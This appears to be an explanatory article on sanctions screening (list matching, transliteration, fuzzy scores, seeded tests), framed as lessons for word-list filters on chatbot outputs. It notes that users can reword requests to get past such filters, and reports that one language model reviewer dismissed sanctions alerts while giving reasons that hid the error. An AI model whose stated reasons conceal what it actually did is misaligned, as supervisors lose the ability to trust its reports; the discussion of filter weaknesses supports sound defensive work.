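# Lessons from financial sanctions screening for keyword and pattern filters on AI outputs

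## Sanctions lists, bank screening and keyword filters: the background

Financial sanctions are legal bans on doing business with particular people, companies, ships or governments. The government or international body that imposes them publishes the names in a sanctions list, and everyone under its authority must comply. Banks do much of the work of finding the listed parties because the money passes through them. In sanctions screening, software compares the names of customers and the names in payment messages with the list, and staff review possible matches. Some companies that run AI chatbots use a similar but simpler technique. They check each reply against a list of words or character patterns before it reaches the user, and block any reply that contains one.

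### The lists and the duties they create

Most international banks check sanctions lists from four publishers. The United Nations Security Council has the shortest list, and nearly all national lists start from it. The European Union and the United Kingdom add names of their own. The American list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. Banks outside the United States check it too. In its *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024), Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, cites as good practice an institution that screens against the American and British lists because so many of its customers' payments are in dollars and pounds.

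The length of these lists depends on what one counts. OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions*, a database that merges official lists from around the world, held 73,920 targets from 96 sources in mid-November 2026. Its file for the UN list had about 1,400 searchable records, the main EU file about 8,300 and the UK file about 7,100. These figures somewhat overstate the number of listed parties because they include attached records such as addresses. The gap is wide for the SDN List. OpenSanctions has 38,455 records for it, whereas *Executive Order 14024 (Russia, 2022) Is the Largest Single Sanctions Program* (2026), a tally of OFAC's own file by the website Good Claude Hunting, found about 18,700 entries in April. Many entries also have aliases. AI Analytics' *OFAC Specially Designated Nationals (SDN)*, another outside count, includes some 30,000 aliases in addition to the entries, so a bank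 that screens against every name on the American list alone has around 50,000 names to look for.

A sanctions list entry usually contains more than a name. One published on 23 November 2026 in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026) gives a man's name in Latin and Arabic letters, his date and place of birth, nationality, gender and national identity number, the legal programme behind the listing, and the exchange company to which OFAC links him. Banks don't have to search for all these details, which are mainly used later to decide whether a customer with the same name is the same man. Older entries often contain less. Some of the 84 outdated parties that the US Treasury removed from the SDN List in July 2026 had too little identifying information for banks to screen effectively, according to its *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*.

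A bank that finds a listed party's money must freeze it. *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021) explains that under American law the owner keeps legal title, but the funds go into a blocked, interest-bearing account and nobody may transfer or otherwise deal with them without OFAC's permission. If no listed party owns the money but the law still forbids the transaction, for instance because the payment is for banned goods, the bank rejects the payment. In both cases it must report what it found to the authorities, which in Britain usually means the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI).

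The difference between freezing and rejecting has practical consequences. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, has assessed more than 150 of them since February 2022. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), which draws on those assessments, describes a payment that bounced back to a retail bank shortly after the original sender had come under sanctions. The bank should have frozen the money, but it returned it to the sender without screening the payment again. Firms reported £37 billion of frozen assets in the UK for 2024–25, up from £24.4 billion a year earlier.

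### One customer and one payment

The standard description of screening comes from the *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, issued in January 2019 by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. The guidance defines screening as "the comparison of one string of text against another to detect similarities" that suggest a possible match. It adds that an alert "is not, by itself, an indication of sanctions risk". An alert means that two pieces of text look alike, but it doesn't establish that they refer to the same person.

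Suppose that on a Monday the UK government adds Daniil Orlov, an invented shipowner born on 4 March 1968, to the UK Sanctions List. The bank, or more often its data vendor, loads the new entry into the screening system, perhaps with extra spellings of the name. About two-thirds of the firms in the FCA's proactive reviews loaded new entries within a day of notification. Until the entry is loaded, screening won't stop Orlov from moving money through the bank.

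That night the software compares the new entry with the bank's whole customer file. Most systems use fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two names are, and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold the bank has chosen. The score for a customer called Daniel Orlov is high enough to raise one. In the morning a first-level reviewer compares the two records and sees that this Orlov was born in 1991 and teaches at a school in Leeds. The reviewer dismisses the alert and records the reason. At some banks a second person must agree, which is called four-eye review. The bank may also add Orlov to a list of known false matches so that the same alert does not recur every night. If his file had lacked a birth date or contained a made-up placeholder, as the FCA found at some firms, the reviewer would have needed longer to decide.

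Two days later a payment arrives from abroad for another customer, a machinery dealer. The message gives the sender as "D. Orlov", so the system raises an alert and holds the payment. An initial and a surname are not enough to clear it, so the reviewer escalates the case to the bank's sanctions specialists, who ask the sending bank for the full name and date of birth. If the date is 4 March 1968 and the other details fit, the bank freezes the money and reports it. If the reply rules out the shipowner, the bank releases the delayed payment. Around 47% of firms told the FCA that they resolve payment alerts within one working day on average, and about a fifth said they take three to five days.

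The schoolteacher's case is customer screening and the machinery dealer's is payment screening, also called transaction screening. They place different demands on a filter. In customer screening, the bank searches its own records, which include birth dates and identity documents, and repeats the search when the list or the records change. It also screens people behind the account, such as the owners of a company. In payment screening, the text comes from outside the bank and consists of a few short fields and perhaps a line about the payment's purpose. The check has to finish before the money moves. The Wolfsberg Group describes real-time screening of cross-border payments as common practice, but considers it often unnecessary for domestic payments, where both banks have already screened their own customers under the same law. In the FCA's reviews, 76% of firms screened customer names daily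 and 73% screened payments at least daily. Of the firms that screened payments, nearly six in ten did so in real time.

### From 912 names to a daily flow

OFAC's *archive of changes to the sdn list* goes back to 1994, and in 2000 the list named 912 parties. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, sanctions became what the US Treasury calls "a tool of first resort", first against terrorist groups and then against a widening range of other targets. *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the Treasury's figures, reports that OFAC's lists had 9,421 parties by 2021. This tenfold rise understates the work of keeping up with the lists, because OFAC also removes names. It made over 12,000 designations in those two decades and withdrew nearly 3,000.

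Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought another jump in additions to the SDN List. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 743 people and organisations added in 2021 and 2,275 in 2022, of which 1,698 were connected with Russia (CNAS 2023). Additions reached 3,135 in 2024 and fell to 1,764 in 2025, according to CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026). Removals have also increased. In July 2026, OFAC added 178 people and entities and removed 133, according to *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), a bulletin from another law firm, Hughes Hubbard.

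A clerk at a small bank could perhaps have checked payments against 912 names, but nobody can check every payment at a large bank by hand against tens of thousands of names and aliases. Two Federal Reserve Board researchers, Allen and Hatfield (2025), write in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* that financial firms automate mainly because of the volume of transactions. Small firms with few customers still do without automation. Four of the 45 screening systems that Latvijas Banka tested at 22 institutions in 2023 were manual. Of the British firms that filed financial crime returns with the FCA for 2024–25, 70% said they used automated screening.

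### A word list in front of a chatbot

A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that writes replies to what users type. Each reply passes through the operator's software before it reaches the user, so the operator can check it there. The simplest check is a lexical filter, a rule that blocks or flags text containing certain words, characters or patterns.

An insurance company planning a takeover under the codename Bluefinch might want to keep its customer-service chatbot from mentioning the plan. An engineer could put the codename on a block list, and the software would then search every reply for that string and replace any reply containing it with a stock apology. A pattern rule works the same way but searches for text of a certain form, such as sixteen digits in a row, which are probably a payment card number. Such rules are fast and cost little to run, and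 anyone can see why they blocked a reply. But they match text without regard to its meaning. The filter would block a harmless answer about a pet bird called Bluefinch, and it would let through a full account of the takeover that never used the codename. To catch that account, the company would need a filter based on what a reply is about, such as an output classifier, which is a model trained to recognise forbidden content.

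A chatbot filter resembles payment screening more than customer screening because it checks a stream of text that someone is waiting for, and the check is useful only if it happens before delivery. Both filters also share a weakness. The Wolfsberg Group wrote in 2019 that screening can never detect every sanctions risk, because a string of text "could be altered and still convey the same meaning". Ordinary prose can be altered in far more ways than the names and addresses the group had in mind.

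### Measuring a filter's mistakes

A filter can miss what it should catch, or flag what it should leave alone. For a bank, Allen and Hatfield note, misses can lead to fines and other enforcement action, and false alarms bring manual reviews, slower payments and unhappy customers. Suppose that a bank screens a million payments, 100 of which really do involve a listed party. The numbers are invented:

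| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly forbidden | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 4,920 | 994,980 | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of forbidden items that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 out of 5,000, or 1.6%. The false share of alerts is the remaining 98.4%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the filter flags, here 4,920 out of 999,900, or about 0.5%. The base rate is the share of all payments that are forbidden, here one in ten thousand.

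In this table, statisticians would call the 0.5% the "false positive rate", while bankers very often use the term for the 98.4%. A teaching page, VIPS's *AI for Sanctions and AML Screening*, uses the banking sense when it refers to "brutal false-positive rates" and says that more than 95% of alerts turn out to be false. A reader who confuses the two rates will be wrong by a factor of about two hundred. The distinction matters even more when comparing bank figures with those for AI filters, because machine-learning researchers generally use the term as statisticians do.

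The false share of alerts also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of payments that are forbidden, which no engineer controls. If 10,000 of the million payments were forbidden, the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, would catch 8,000 of them and wrongly flag about 4,870 innocent ones. The false share would drop from 98% to 38%. Real base rates in banking are very low. Among the screening firms in the FCA's returns for 2024–25, 95% had not found a single true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had not found one among their payments, though some may have missed matches. A bank can count its false alerts because its staff close them one by one, but a missed name leaves no alert to count. Latvijas Banka therefore wants institutions to feed known listed names into their systems and see which ones fail to set off an alert.

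Most people whose names pass through a bank's filter are like the schoolteacher in Leeds. They have nothing to hide and never learn that the filter exists. A few are like the shipowner and have strong reasons to get around it. A chatbot's word list also screens both kinds of people, and those who want the forbidden text can reword a request and try again within seconds. What can we learn from the long record of list matching about using word lists to stop people who want to get past them?

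## What counts as a match, and what spelling across scripts does to it

The word "match" has three meanings in sanctions screening. Two names can be identical character for character, they can be similar enough on some measure for software to raise an alert, or they can belong to the same person. A bank must freeze the money only in the third case.

OFSI's *UK financial sanctions general guidance* uses "name match" for a customer whose name agrees with a list entry, and likely "target match" for one who also fits the rest of the entry. The Wolfsberg Group's 2019 glossary is less careful. It defines a "true match" as a result in which the screened characters match the details of a listed party. Read literally, this requires only that the text match, not that the customer be the listed party.

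Two different people can have the same name. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood, who have different fathers, national identity numbers and home cities. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule-based program OpenSanctions used to compare records gave the two men a score of 0.98, close to the maximum. One person's name can also be spelled several ways. Muammar Gaddafi, whom the UN and the United States sanctioned in 2011, was el-Qaddafi in the New York Times and Gadhafi in Associated Press reports. The Los Angeles Times defended its choice of Kadafi in *Here we go again* (2011).

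OFAC's *Weak Aliases*, a page of answers to common questions, gives banks a sequence of checks for deciding whether a matching name belongs to the listed person. The bank first confirms that the alert comes from an OFAC list and not some other watch list. It then checks that a person's name hasn't matched a ship or a company, and that more than one part of the name agrees, because a shared surname alone is not a valid match. Finally, it compares the birth date, nationality, passport number and other details in the entry with what it knows about its customer, and gets more information if it knows too little.

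### From raw text to a score

A computer treats "Orlov" and "ORLOV" as different strings, so screening software first normalises both names, removing differences that don't help establish identity. It puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and replaces accented letters with plain ones. Many systems also drop titles such as "Mr" or "Sheikh" and company suffixes such as "Ltd". These steps turn the invented company names "Orlov Shipping Ltd." and "ORLOV SHIPPING LIMITED" into "orlov shipping". Apple once missed a listed company because its software did not match "SIS DOO" with the list's "SIS d.o.o.".

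Publishers can remove some of these differences at the source. According to the British foreign ministry's notice *UK Sanctions List change to the lists format*, the UK list's name fields now accept only characters that can be sent in messages on SWIFT, the interbank payment network. Normalisation can also cause false matches, because it gives the same name to unrelated firms whose names differ only in the suffix.

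The software then measures how far apart the normalised names are. The oldest common measure is edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. OSAMA becomes USAMA with one substitution, so the distance is 1. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity, here 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

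Jaro-Winkler similarity rewards shared letters in roughly the same places and gives a bonus for a shared beginning. For names of lengths a and b, the calculation starts with the Jaro score:

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

Here m is the number of matching letters, and t is half the number of matching letters that appear in a different order in the two names. Two letters match if they are identical and not too far apart, which for names of six or seven letters means at most two places. Winkler's bonus is then added:

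JW = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

where p is the number of identical letters at the start, up to four. The bonus suits typing errors in English names, which tend to come later in the word.

Phonetic codes reduce each name to a rough record of its sound. Soundex, the best known, keeps the first letter and turns the next few consonants into digits, with similar-sounding consonants sharing a digit. Smith and Smyth both become S530. Token-set comparison splits each name into words and ignores their order and any repetition, so "Orlov, Daniil" and "Daniil Orlov" score 100. The widely used RapidFuzz library also gives 100 to "Daniil Orlov" and "Daniil Petrovich Orlov", because every word of the shorter name occurs in the longer one. This is useful when a bank's file lacks a patronymic, but it also means that a file holding only one common name will score 100 against every longer name that contains it.

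Most systems combine several measures. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* describes how the agency's free public search page scores names. The tool compares the whole name with each listed name by Jaro-Winkler. It also splits the name into parts, compares each part by Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and computes a composite score. The user gets the higher of the two scores. OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021, and its *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) warned that results might differ and advised anyone who had tested the old version to test again. According to OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, its developers released an imitation of the tool in June 2026, which they had to reverse-engineer from OFAC's explanations and the live page's behaviour. The imitation takes the best score over every listed alias and can subtract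 points if the birth date or country conflicts.

Users must choose their own match threshold. OFAC doesn't recommend one, because the facts of each search and the risks of each user differ. The commercial tool in LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search* has a default of 84%, and most customers of another product choose 80%, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*. These percentages aren't comparable, because each product calculates its scores differently. The choice also depends on whether a missed match or a false one is worse. In the test by Smith and colleagues, OpenSanctions' rule-based program ran at a threshold of 0.15 because its operators would rather review too many pairs than miss a match. It caught 99.4% of true matches, and 84.5% of the pairs it accepted were true matches. That precision was measured on a collection in which more than three-quarters of the pairs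 were true matches, a far higher share than a bank would see in its payments.

### Two pairs in the wrong order

QADDAFI and GADHAFI are two spellings of one man's surname. Each has seven letters, and they differ in two places: Q versus G, and D versus H. The edit distance is therefore 2, and the similarity is 1 − 2/7, or 71%. Five letters match in order, so the Jaro score is (5/7 + 5/7 + 1)/3, or 0.81. Jaro-Winkler adds a bonus when the opening letters match, but the first letters differ here, so its score is also 0.81.

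The similar names CORTEZ and CORTES can belong to strangers. A credit report by the American bureau TransUnion once linked a car buyer called Cortez to a listed woman called Cortes. The names have six letters each and differ only in the last, so the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 83%. Five letters match, so the Jaro score is (5/6 + 5/6 + 1)/3, or 0.89. The full bonus for the shared opening CORT raises the final score to 0.93.

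| | QADDAFI / GADHAFI | CORTEZ / CORTES |
|---|---|---|
| Same person? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Edit distance | 2 | 1 |
| Edit similarity | 71% | 83% |
| Jaro-Winkler | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Soundex | Q310, G310 | C632, C632 |

A bank that uses edit similarity must set its threshold at 71% or lower to catch GADHAFI when the list has QADDAFI, but above 83% to avoid flagging Ms Cortez. No threshold does both. Jaro-Winkler has the same problem, with corresponding limits of 0.81 and 0.93. Soundex is worse, because it gives the strangers identical codes and gives the one man two different codes. His codes differ because Soundex always keeps the first letter, which varies between spellings of his name.

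Even a closer pair of spellings doesn't solve the problem. GADDAFI and GADHAFI differ by one letter and have a Jaro-Winkler score of exactly 14/15, the same as CORTEZ and CORTES.

A better measure of spelling difference could help a little. Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, note that edit distance gives every swap the same weight, so changing Q to G counts as much as changing Q to M, although only the first is routine in Arabic names. A programmer could give that swap less weight. But Z and S also alternate routinely in Spanish surnames, and Cortez is an established variant of Cortés. By the same reasoning, that swap should get less weight too, which would make Ms Cortez's surname an even closer match to the listed woman's. The fault is in relying on surnames alone to identify people. Ms Cortez's birth date would have distinguished her from the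 listed woman.

A simpler remedy for QADDAFI and GADHAFI is to put both spellings on the list. A search for either name then finds an identical string, and the bank can keep its threshold high. This works only if somebody knows the spellings beforehand.

### Why one name has several correct spellings

Transliteration means writing a name from one script in the letters of another. Arabic and English letters don't correspond one to one, so the same Arabic name can have several English spellings. The first consonant of Gaddafi's surname has no English equivalent. Scholars write it as Q, others prefer K, and Libyans often pronounce it as a G. According to TheBlaze's *Just how the heck do you spell Qaddafi* (2011), the next consonant sounds like the "th" in "then" in formal Arabic but like a D or a Z in dialect, and speakers hold it longer because it is doubled. These differences led to the spellings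 Qaddafi, Qazzafi, Qadhdhafi and Qaththafi. Arabic writing also usually omits short vowels, so a writer working only from the Arabic text must supply them, and newspapers differ on whether Gaddafi's first name begins Mua- or Moa-.

Three possible first letters, eight ways of writing the middle consonant (d, dh, th or z, each single or doubled), a single or double f and a final i or y give 3 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 96 spellings of the surname, not counting variants of Muammar. Many of these are in use, though not all. ABC News listed 112 spellings of the name in 2009, according to TIME's *How Do You Spell 'Gaddafi?'*. VIAF's *Qaddafi, Muammar*, his entry in an international file that pools library catalogues, has 608 alternate forms, some in other scripts.

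Even the owner of a name may not use one consistent spelling. According to TIME, the Libyan leader signed a 1986 letter to schoolchildren in Minnesota "Moammar El-Gadhafi". PBS's *Gadhafi, Kaddafi or Gathafi* describes a passport with "Gathafi" on it and an official website that used "AL Gathafi" in its banner and "Al Qaddafi" further in.

Russian spelling is more regular, but countries have different conventions for writing it in Latin letters. The Soviet leader's name is spelled Khrushchev in English, Chruschtschow in German and Khrouchtchev in French. Turkish writes the "sh" sound as ş, which becomes "s" when software strips the accent. There are also competing official standards. Osterrieder (2026), in *Sanctions Screening & Transaction Network Analysis*, counts five main ones for Arabic and names rival systems for Cyrillic and Chinese.

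The Latin spelling of a Chinese name also depends on which pronunciation it follows. The surname 張 is Zhang in pinyin, the system of mainland China, Chang in the older Wade-Giles system, and often Cheung in Hong Kong, where people speak Cantonese. Zhang and Cheung are three edits apart in six letters, so they are only 50% similar, and no bank could search at that level without getting more alerts than it could handle. Different Chinese surnames can also share a Latin spelling. Chang is the pinyin spelling of a different surname, and pinyin without tone marks gives many unrelated surnames the same spelling.

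### Strong and weak aliases

List publishers deal with variant spellings mainly by including aliases. The *Format guide for the UK Sanctions List* explains that all entries for one person share a reference number, so a bank can tell that the names belong together. Many entries also include the name in its original script. Data vendors add their own spellings, which the Wolfsberg Group considers one advantage of buying a list from them.

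Aliases are less common than the Gaddafi case might suggest. In Smith and colleagues' collection, drawn from 293 official and public sources, only 13.8% of records had an alias. A program that ignored transliteration would go wrong on the 3.8% of pairs in which one name was in Latin letters and the other was not.

Some aliases are real but useless for searching. OFAC gives the example of Hacene Allane, whose entry includes the useful search term "AHCENE, Cheib" as well as "HASSAN THE OLD". OFAC marks names like the second as weak aliases. For a review it published in 2011, OFAC used a computer program to check every alias on the SDN List for five features that tend to cause false alerts: short strings, digits, nicknames such as "Ahmed the Tall", place references such as "Ahmed the Sudanese", and names made of a common prefix and one other word, such as "Mr. Smith". OFAC specialists then decided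 each flagged case, and the agency said it would treat new aliases the same way.

OFAC does not generally expect banks to screen for weak aliases. It publishes them to help reviewers confirm or dismiss alerts raised for other reasons. A bank that processes a forbidden payment has broken the law even if a weak alias was the only clue. But OFAC will generally not fine the bank if it had no other reason to know and runs a rigorous compliance programme.

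Banks elsewhere have less guidance. Latvijas Banka notes that the EU and the UN have made no clear statement about weak aliases, and it commends an institution that decided against screening them, wrote down its reasons and tested the effect where it could. It criticises another that skipped the written assessment. That institution also didn't know that its vendor had relabelled some officially strong names as weak.

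### A test with Turkish names

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts*, measured how many names are missed because of spelling across scripts, using one country's conventions. Huyut works for a Turkish bank but used no customer data. The watch list contained 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU lists as of 4 November 2026, all with a birth date and a name in Latin letters. The American list is missing because its server was unreachable that day. Huyut registered the hypotheses and tests before running any language model on the study's data.

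The 12,200 customers were synthetic, and 1,200 of them represented listed people. There were 200 for each of six name conditions: the exact listed name, a good alias, a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name (such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman), a Turkish version of a name from Cyrillic, a name with words reordered or left out, and a name with one or two typing errors. The other 11,000 were innocent, and many were namesakes or near-namesakes of listed people.

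The screen normalised each name, using Turkish rules for upper and lower case because Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless i. It then compared the name with every Latin name on the list by token-set similarity, and raised an alert when the score was 85 or above. A second version added embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to text so that related texts get similar numbers. This model could also compare a Latin name with one in Arabic or Cyrillic letters.

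| Name condition (200 customers each) | Fuzzy matching | Fuzzy matching and embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact listed name | 100% | 100% |
| Listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Words reordered or dropped | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |

The figures measure recall, counting only alerts on the right list entry. Fuzzy matching handled accidental changes such as typing errors and missing words well, but it missed 62 of the 200 people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. The Turkish spelling Abdurrahman illustrates the difficulty, because it joins the three words of Abd al-Rahman into one, leaving no whole word in common, and also changes two letters.

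Embeddings found 22 more listed people, ten of them with Arabic names and eleven with Cyrillic names. They also raised the number of alerts from 5,823 to 7,383, or about 70 more for each additional person found. A real bank would get far more extra alerts per person found, because listed customers are much rarer there.

Recall was 100% for listed aliases because the list already contained those spellings. The missed Turkish spellings were no stranger than many of those aliases, but nobody had added them to the list. Huyut generated the names by rule, though, so names in real Turkish bank records may differ from the list more or less than these did.

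### Language models as alert reviewers

In the experiment's second stage, three openly available language models acted as first-level reviewers. For each alert, a model received the customer's record, the full list entry and a 291-word bank policy. The policy allowed dismissal only on clear evidence, meaning a birth date that conflicted with every listed date or a name that was truly different. Small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count, and neither did differences in spelling or transliteration. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that dismissed an alert if the dates conflicted and otherwise passed it to a senior investigator.

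The three models reduced the number of innocent customers sent to the investigator. Under fuzzy matching alone, the rule sent 24.4 for every 1,000 customers screened, while the models sent 16.9, 7.0 and 0.6. Neither a date rule nor a fuzzy score can clear a near-namesake who shares a listed person's birth date but has a different surname, and such customers accounted for most of the reduction.

Huyut had registered a safety test, which a model would pass if it wrongly dismissed listed people at a rate no more than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed. They dismissed between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert, and the rule dismissed 1.8%.

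But the rule should have dismissed none, since no listed person was meant to have a conflicting date of birth. Huyut traced the rule's misses to a fault in the program that generated the test customers. To create a small discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. If the result was an impossible or very late day, the program substituted the 18th, which is a real conflict under the policy for someone born on the 30th, for example. The rule had followed the policy in dismissing the 21 customers affected, and the models had been marked correct for keeping alerts they should have dismissed.

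Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 2.5 to 3.2 points, above the two-point limit for every model, so the safety claim failed. This second analysis came after the fact, and Huyut did not rerun the models on corrected data. It is still more credible than the registered result, which rested on errors in the test.

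The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek's model mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, against the policy's explicit wording. Google's Gemma often took reordered or mistyped names for different ones. Alibaba's Qwen usually assessed the name and date correctly but dismissed the alert anyway, so a supervisor who read only its reasons would have noticed nothing wrong. Huyut concludes that a fixed rule should compare the dates, and that human checks should concentrate on the alerts a model dismisses. The models' 17 to 24 misses were still fewer than the 83 listed people whom fuzzy matching had already missed, and no human or model reviewer could catch those because their names raised no alert.

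A language model may do worse in some scripts partly because it applies a stricter threshold for calling two names a match. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) gave an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B, pairs of names and asked whether both belonged to one person. The true pairs joined a person's usual name to an alias, birth name or pseudonym, which is harder than recognising a respelling. When asked in Marathi, the model accepted 35.1% of true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. It rejected nearly all the false pairs in both scripts.

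In a companion test in Malayalam, a South Indian language with its own script, the model accepted only 5.3% of true pairs. Yet its internal scores ranked a true pair above a false one about 92% of the time, so much of the error came from a misplaced cutoff. For the Marathi names, adding a single constant to the model's score raised its average accuracy over true and false pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%, because the scores were already mostly in the right order. No constant can help with QADDAFI and CORTEZ, because there the names of strangers score higher than the name of the right man.

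### Inherited spellings and chosen ones

Nobody in Huyut's test was trying to escape a match. A man's name is spelled Abdurrahman in Turkey because that is the usual spelling there, and the same form will appear on his passport, tax records and bank account. Another man, who knows that Abd al-Rahman is on a list, might open an account as Abdurrahman to avoid a match. The two strings are identical, so a similarity score can't be used to distinguish an inherited spelling from a chosen one. But the bank can prepare for them differently, because inherited spellings follow conventions that exist before the customer arrives.

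In *JRC-Names*, Steinberger, Pouliquen and colleagues (2013) at the European Commission describe a database of names built from seven years of news in many languages. Their software prepares each new name for comparison by writing it in lower-case Latin letters and applying rules based on observed spelling habits. Among other changes, it removes accents, reduces double consonants to single ones, turns "ou" into "u" and drops "al-". Malik al-Saïdoullaïev becomes "malik saidulaiev". The software then deletes the vowels, leaving "mlk sdlv", and compares the name with others that have the same consonants. It automatically merges two names if their similarity score is above 0.94.

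The researchers chose that high threshold to avoid merging the names of different people, and they accept that it leaves work for staff. Under their published rules, QADDAFI and GADHAFI reduce to "qdf" and "gdhf", so the software would never compare them. Staff spend about an hour a day on corrections, and they can merge such variants by hand or fetch more from Wikipedia.

The team covers grammatical endings without waiting for examples of them. One Slovene pattern covers nearly a hundred forms of "Tony Blair", including some that no Slovene would write. By July 2011 the public database held 205,000 names and about as many variants. Gaddafi had 413 variants, counting those in other scripts, and the Georgian president Mikhail Saakashvili had 256. Almost two-thirds of the names had none.

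A family of inherited spellings can therefore be large and still be possible to list in advance, though the list is never quite complete. Steinberger and colleagues were adding some 430 variants a week. Famous names are also easier to list. Reporters around the world had spelled Gaddafi's name for decades, but few people have written about an obscure shipping agent, so a vendor must generate his variants by rule and guess which will occur. Any generated spelling may also be an innocent person's real name, as Cortez was.

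Someone trying to get past a filter may choose another accepted transliteration of a name, which a good alias list will catch along with the innocent uses. If they choose a spelling that isn't an accepted transliteration, no earlier record of how people write the name will contain it, and the bank will catch it only if it still scores above the threshold. Huyut's 69% and 90.5% therefore can't serve as estimates of recall against a motivated evader. They describe people whose spelling was settled without regard to the filter, whereas an evader could aim for the spellings it misses. Smith and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark does not cover robustness to deliberate evasion.

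Word lists for chatbots also have inherited variants. An engineer who blocks "sulphur" can add "sulfur" before the product launches, along with plurals and French translations of other words on the list. These additions don't account for a user who rewords on purpose.

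## How many listed names the screens catch

Measuring a screen's recall requires knowing how many listed people there were to find, which nobody knows in ordinary business. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tried to find out by collecting about 15 million real customer records from all the banks it licenses and comparing them with two sanctions lists. CBUAE's *Thematic Review on Compliance with Screening Against UAE Local List* (2026) reports 15 matches with the national terrorism list, two of which the authorities had already ruled false, and five with the UN list, two of them on only part of a name. The banks had already found all of these matches.

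CBUAE concluded that screening works effectively across the sector, but its result is good evidence only for names that banks record much as the list spells them. CBUAE compared full names by edit distance, with a threshold of 90% for the national list and 95% for the UN list. At 95%, a 20-character name can differ from the list entry by only one character. If a listed customer's account carried a more distant spelling, CBUAE's search would have missed it, and the bank's might have too.

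### Tests with planted names

Supervisors can measure how many listed names a bank's screening system catches by running a seeded test. The supervisor, or a company it hires, compiles a file of names from sanctions lists, the bank runs the file through its system, and the supervisor counts the names that raise an alert. Because every name in the file is on a list, the share that raises a correct alert is the system's recall on that file.

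Banks find this hard to do on their own. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) reviewed screening systems in 2017, and most of the institutions told it that effectiveness was among the harder things to test because they needed dummy data. HKMA's *Feedback from Thematic Reviews of AIs’ Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018) sets out what it found. ("AIs" here are authorised institutions, Hong Kong's term for banks and similar firms.)

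A test file usually has two main parts. The first contains names exactly as they appear on the list, and the second contains names that a program has altered slightly. McGlynn (2018), in *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs’ Sanctions Screening Systems*, told Hong Kong's banks that the unchanged names show whether the system can make an exact match and whether its lists are complete, while the altered ones test its fuzzy matching.

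*2021 Thematic Review*, by Herquin, Smith and Hodgson, describes the file that Guernsey's financial regulator used to test 21 firms, most of them banks. It held 5,000 unchanged names, 5,000 altered ones and 100 clean names that were on no list. The clean names guard against cheating, because a system that flagged every name would otherwise get a perfect score.

The program made only one change to each altered name. The three officials illustrated the types of change with their own names: Wade Hodgson became Wade Hodson, Nick Herquin became Mick Herquin, and Darren Michael Smith became Darren Smith. A screen that relies on edit distance would score the first two pairs as 92% similar but the third as only 60%, because removing the middle name and a space deletes eight of the 20 characters. A screen that uses token-set comparison would score the third pair as 100%.

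CBUAE had run the same kind of test on 30 institutions in September 2020 and gave each institution its results privately. Its *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) publishes only global benchmarks. These date from July 2020, two months before the test, so they can't be the 30 institutions' scores, and CBUAE does not say how many systems they cover.

| Share of planted names caught | Unchanged names | Altered names |
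|---|---|---|
| Guernsey firms, customer screening | 96% | 84% |
| Guernsey firms, payment screening | 97% | 94% |
| Global benchmark, customer screening | 97.46% | 90.59% |
| Global benchmark, payment screening | 96.26% | 91.82% |

At Guernsey's average, a customer screen would miss 200 of the 5,000 unchanged names and 800 of the 5,000 altered ones. Fuzzy matching always involves a threshold, and some altered names will fall below it. The 200 missed unchanged names are more surprising, since an exact comparison with a complete list would have found them all.

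Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, reported on a test of 23 firms in 2023 and had no findings against 19 of them. Of the other four, three were running an outdated version of a screening tool and one had not switched on fuzzy matching. Two of the firms with outdated software used more than one tool, and found that a name that triggered an alert in one did not trigger one in another. The JFSC concluded that firms were generally screening effectively, but it published no percentages and did not say what score a firm needed to pass, so its result can't be compared with Guernsey's.

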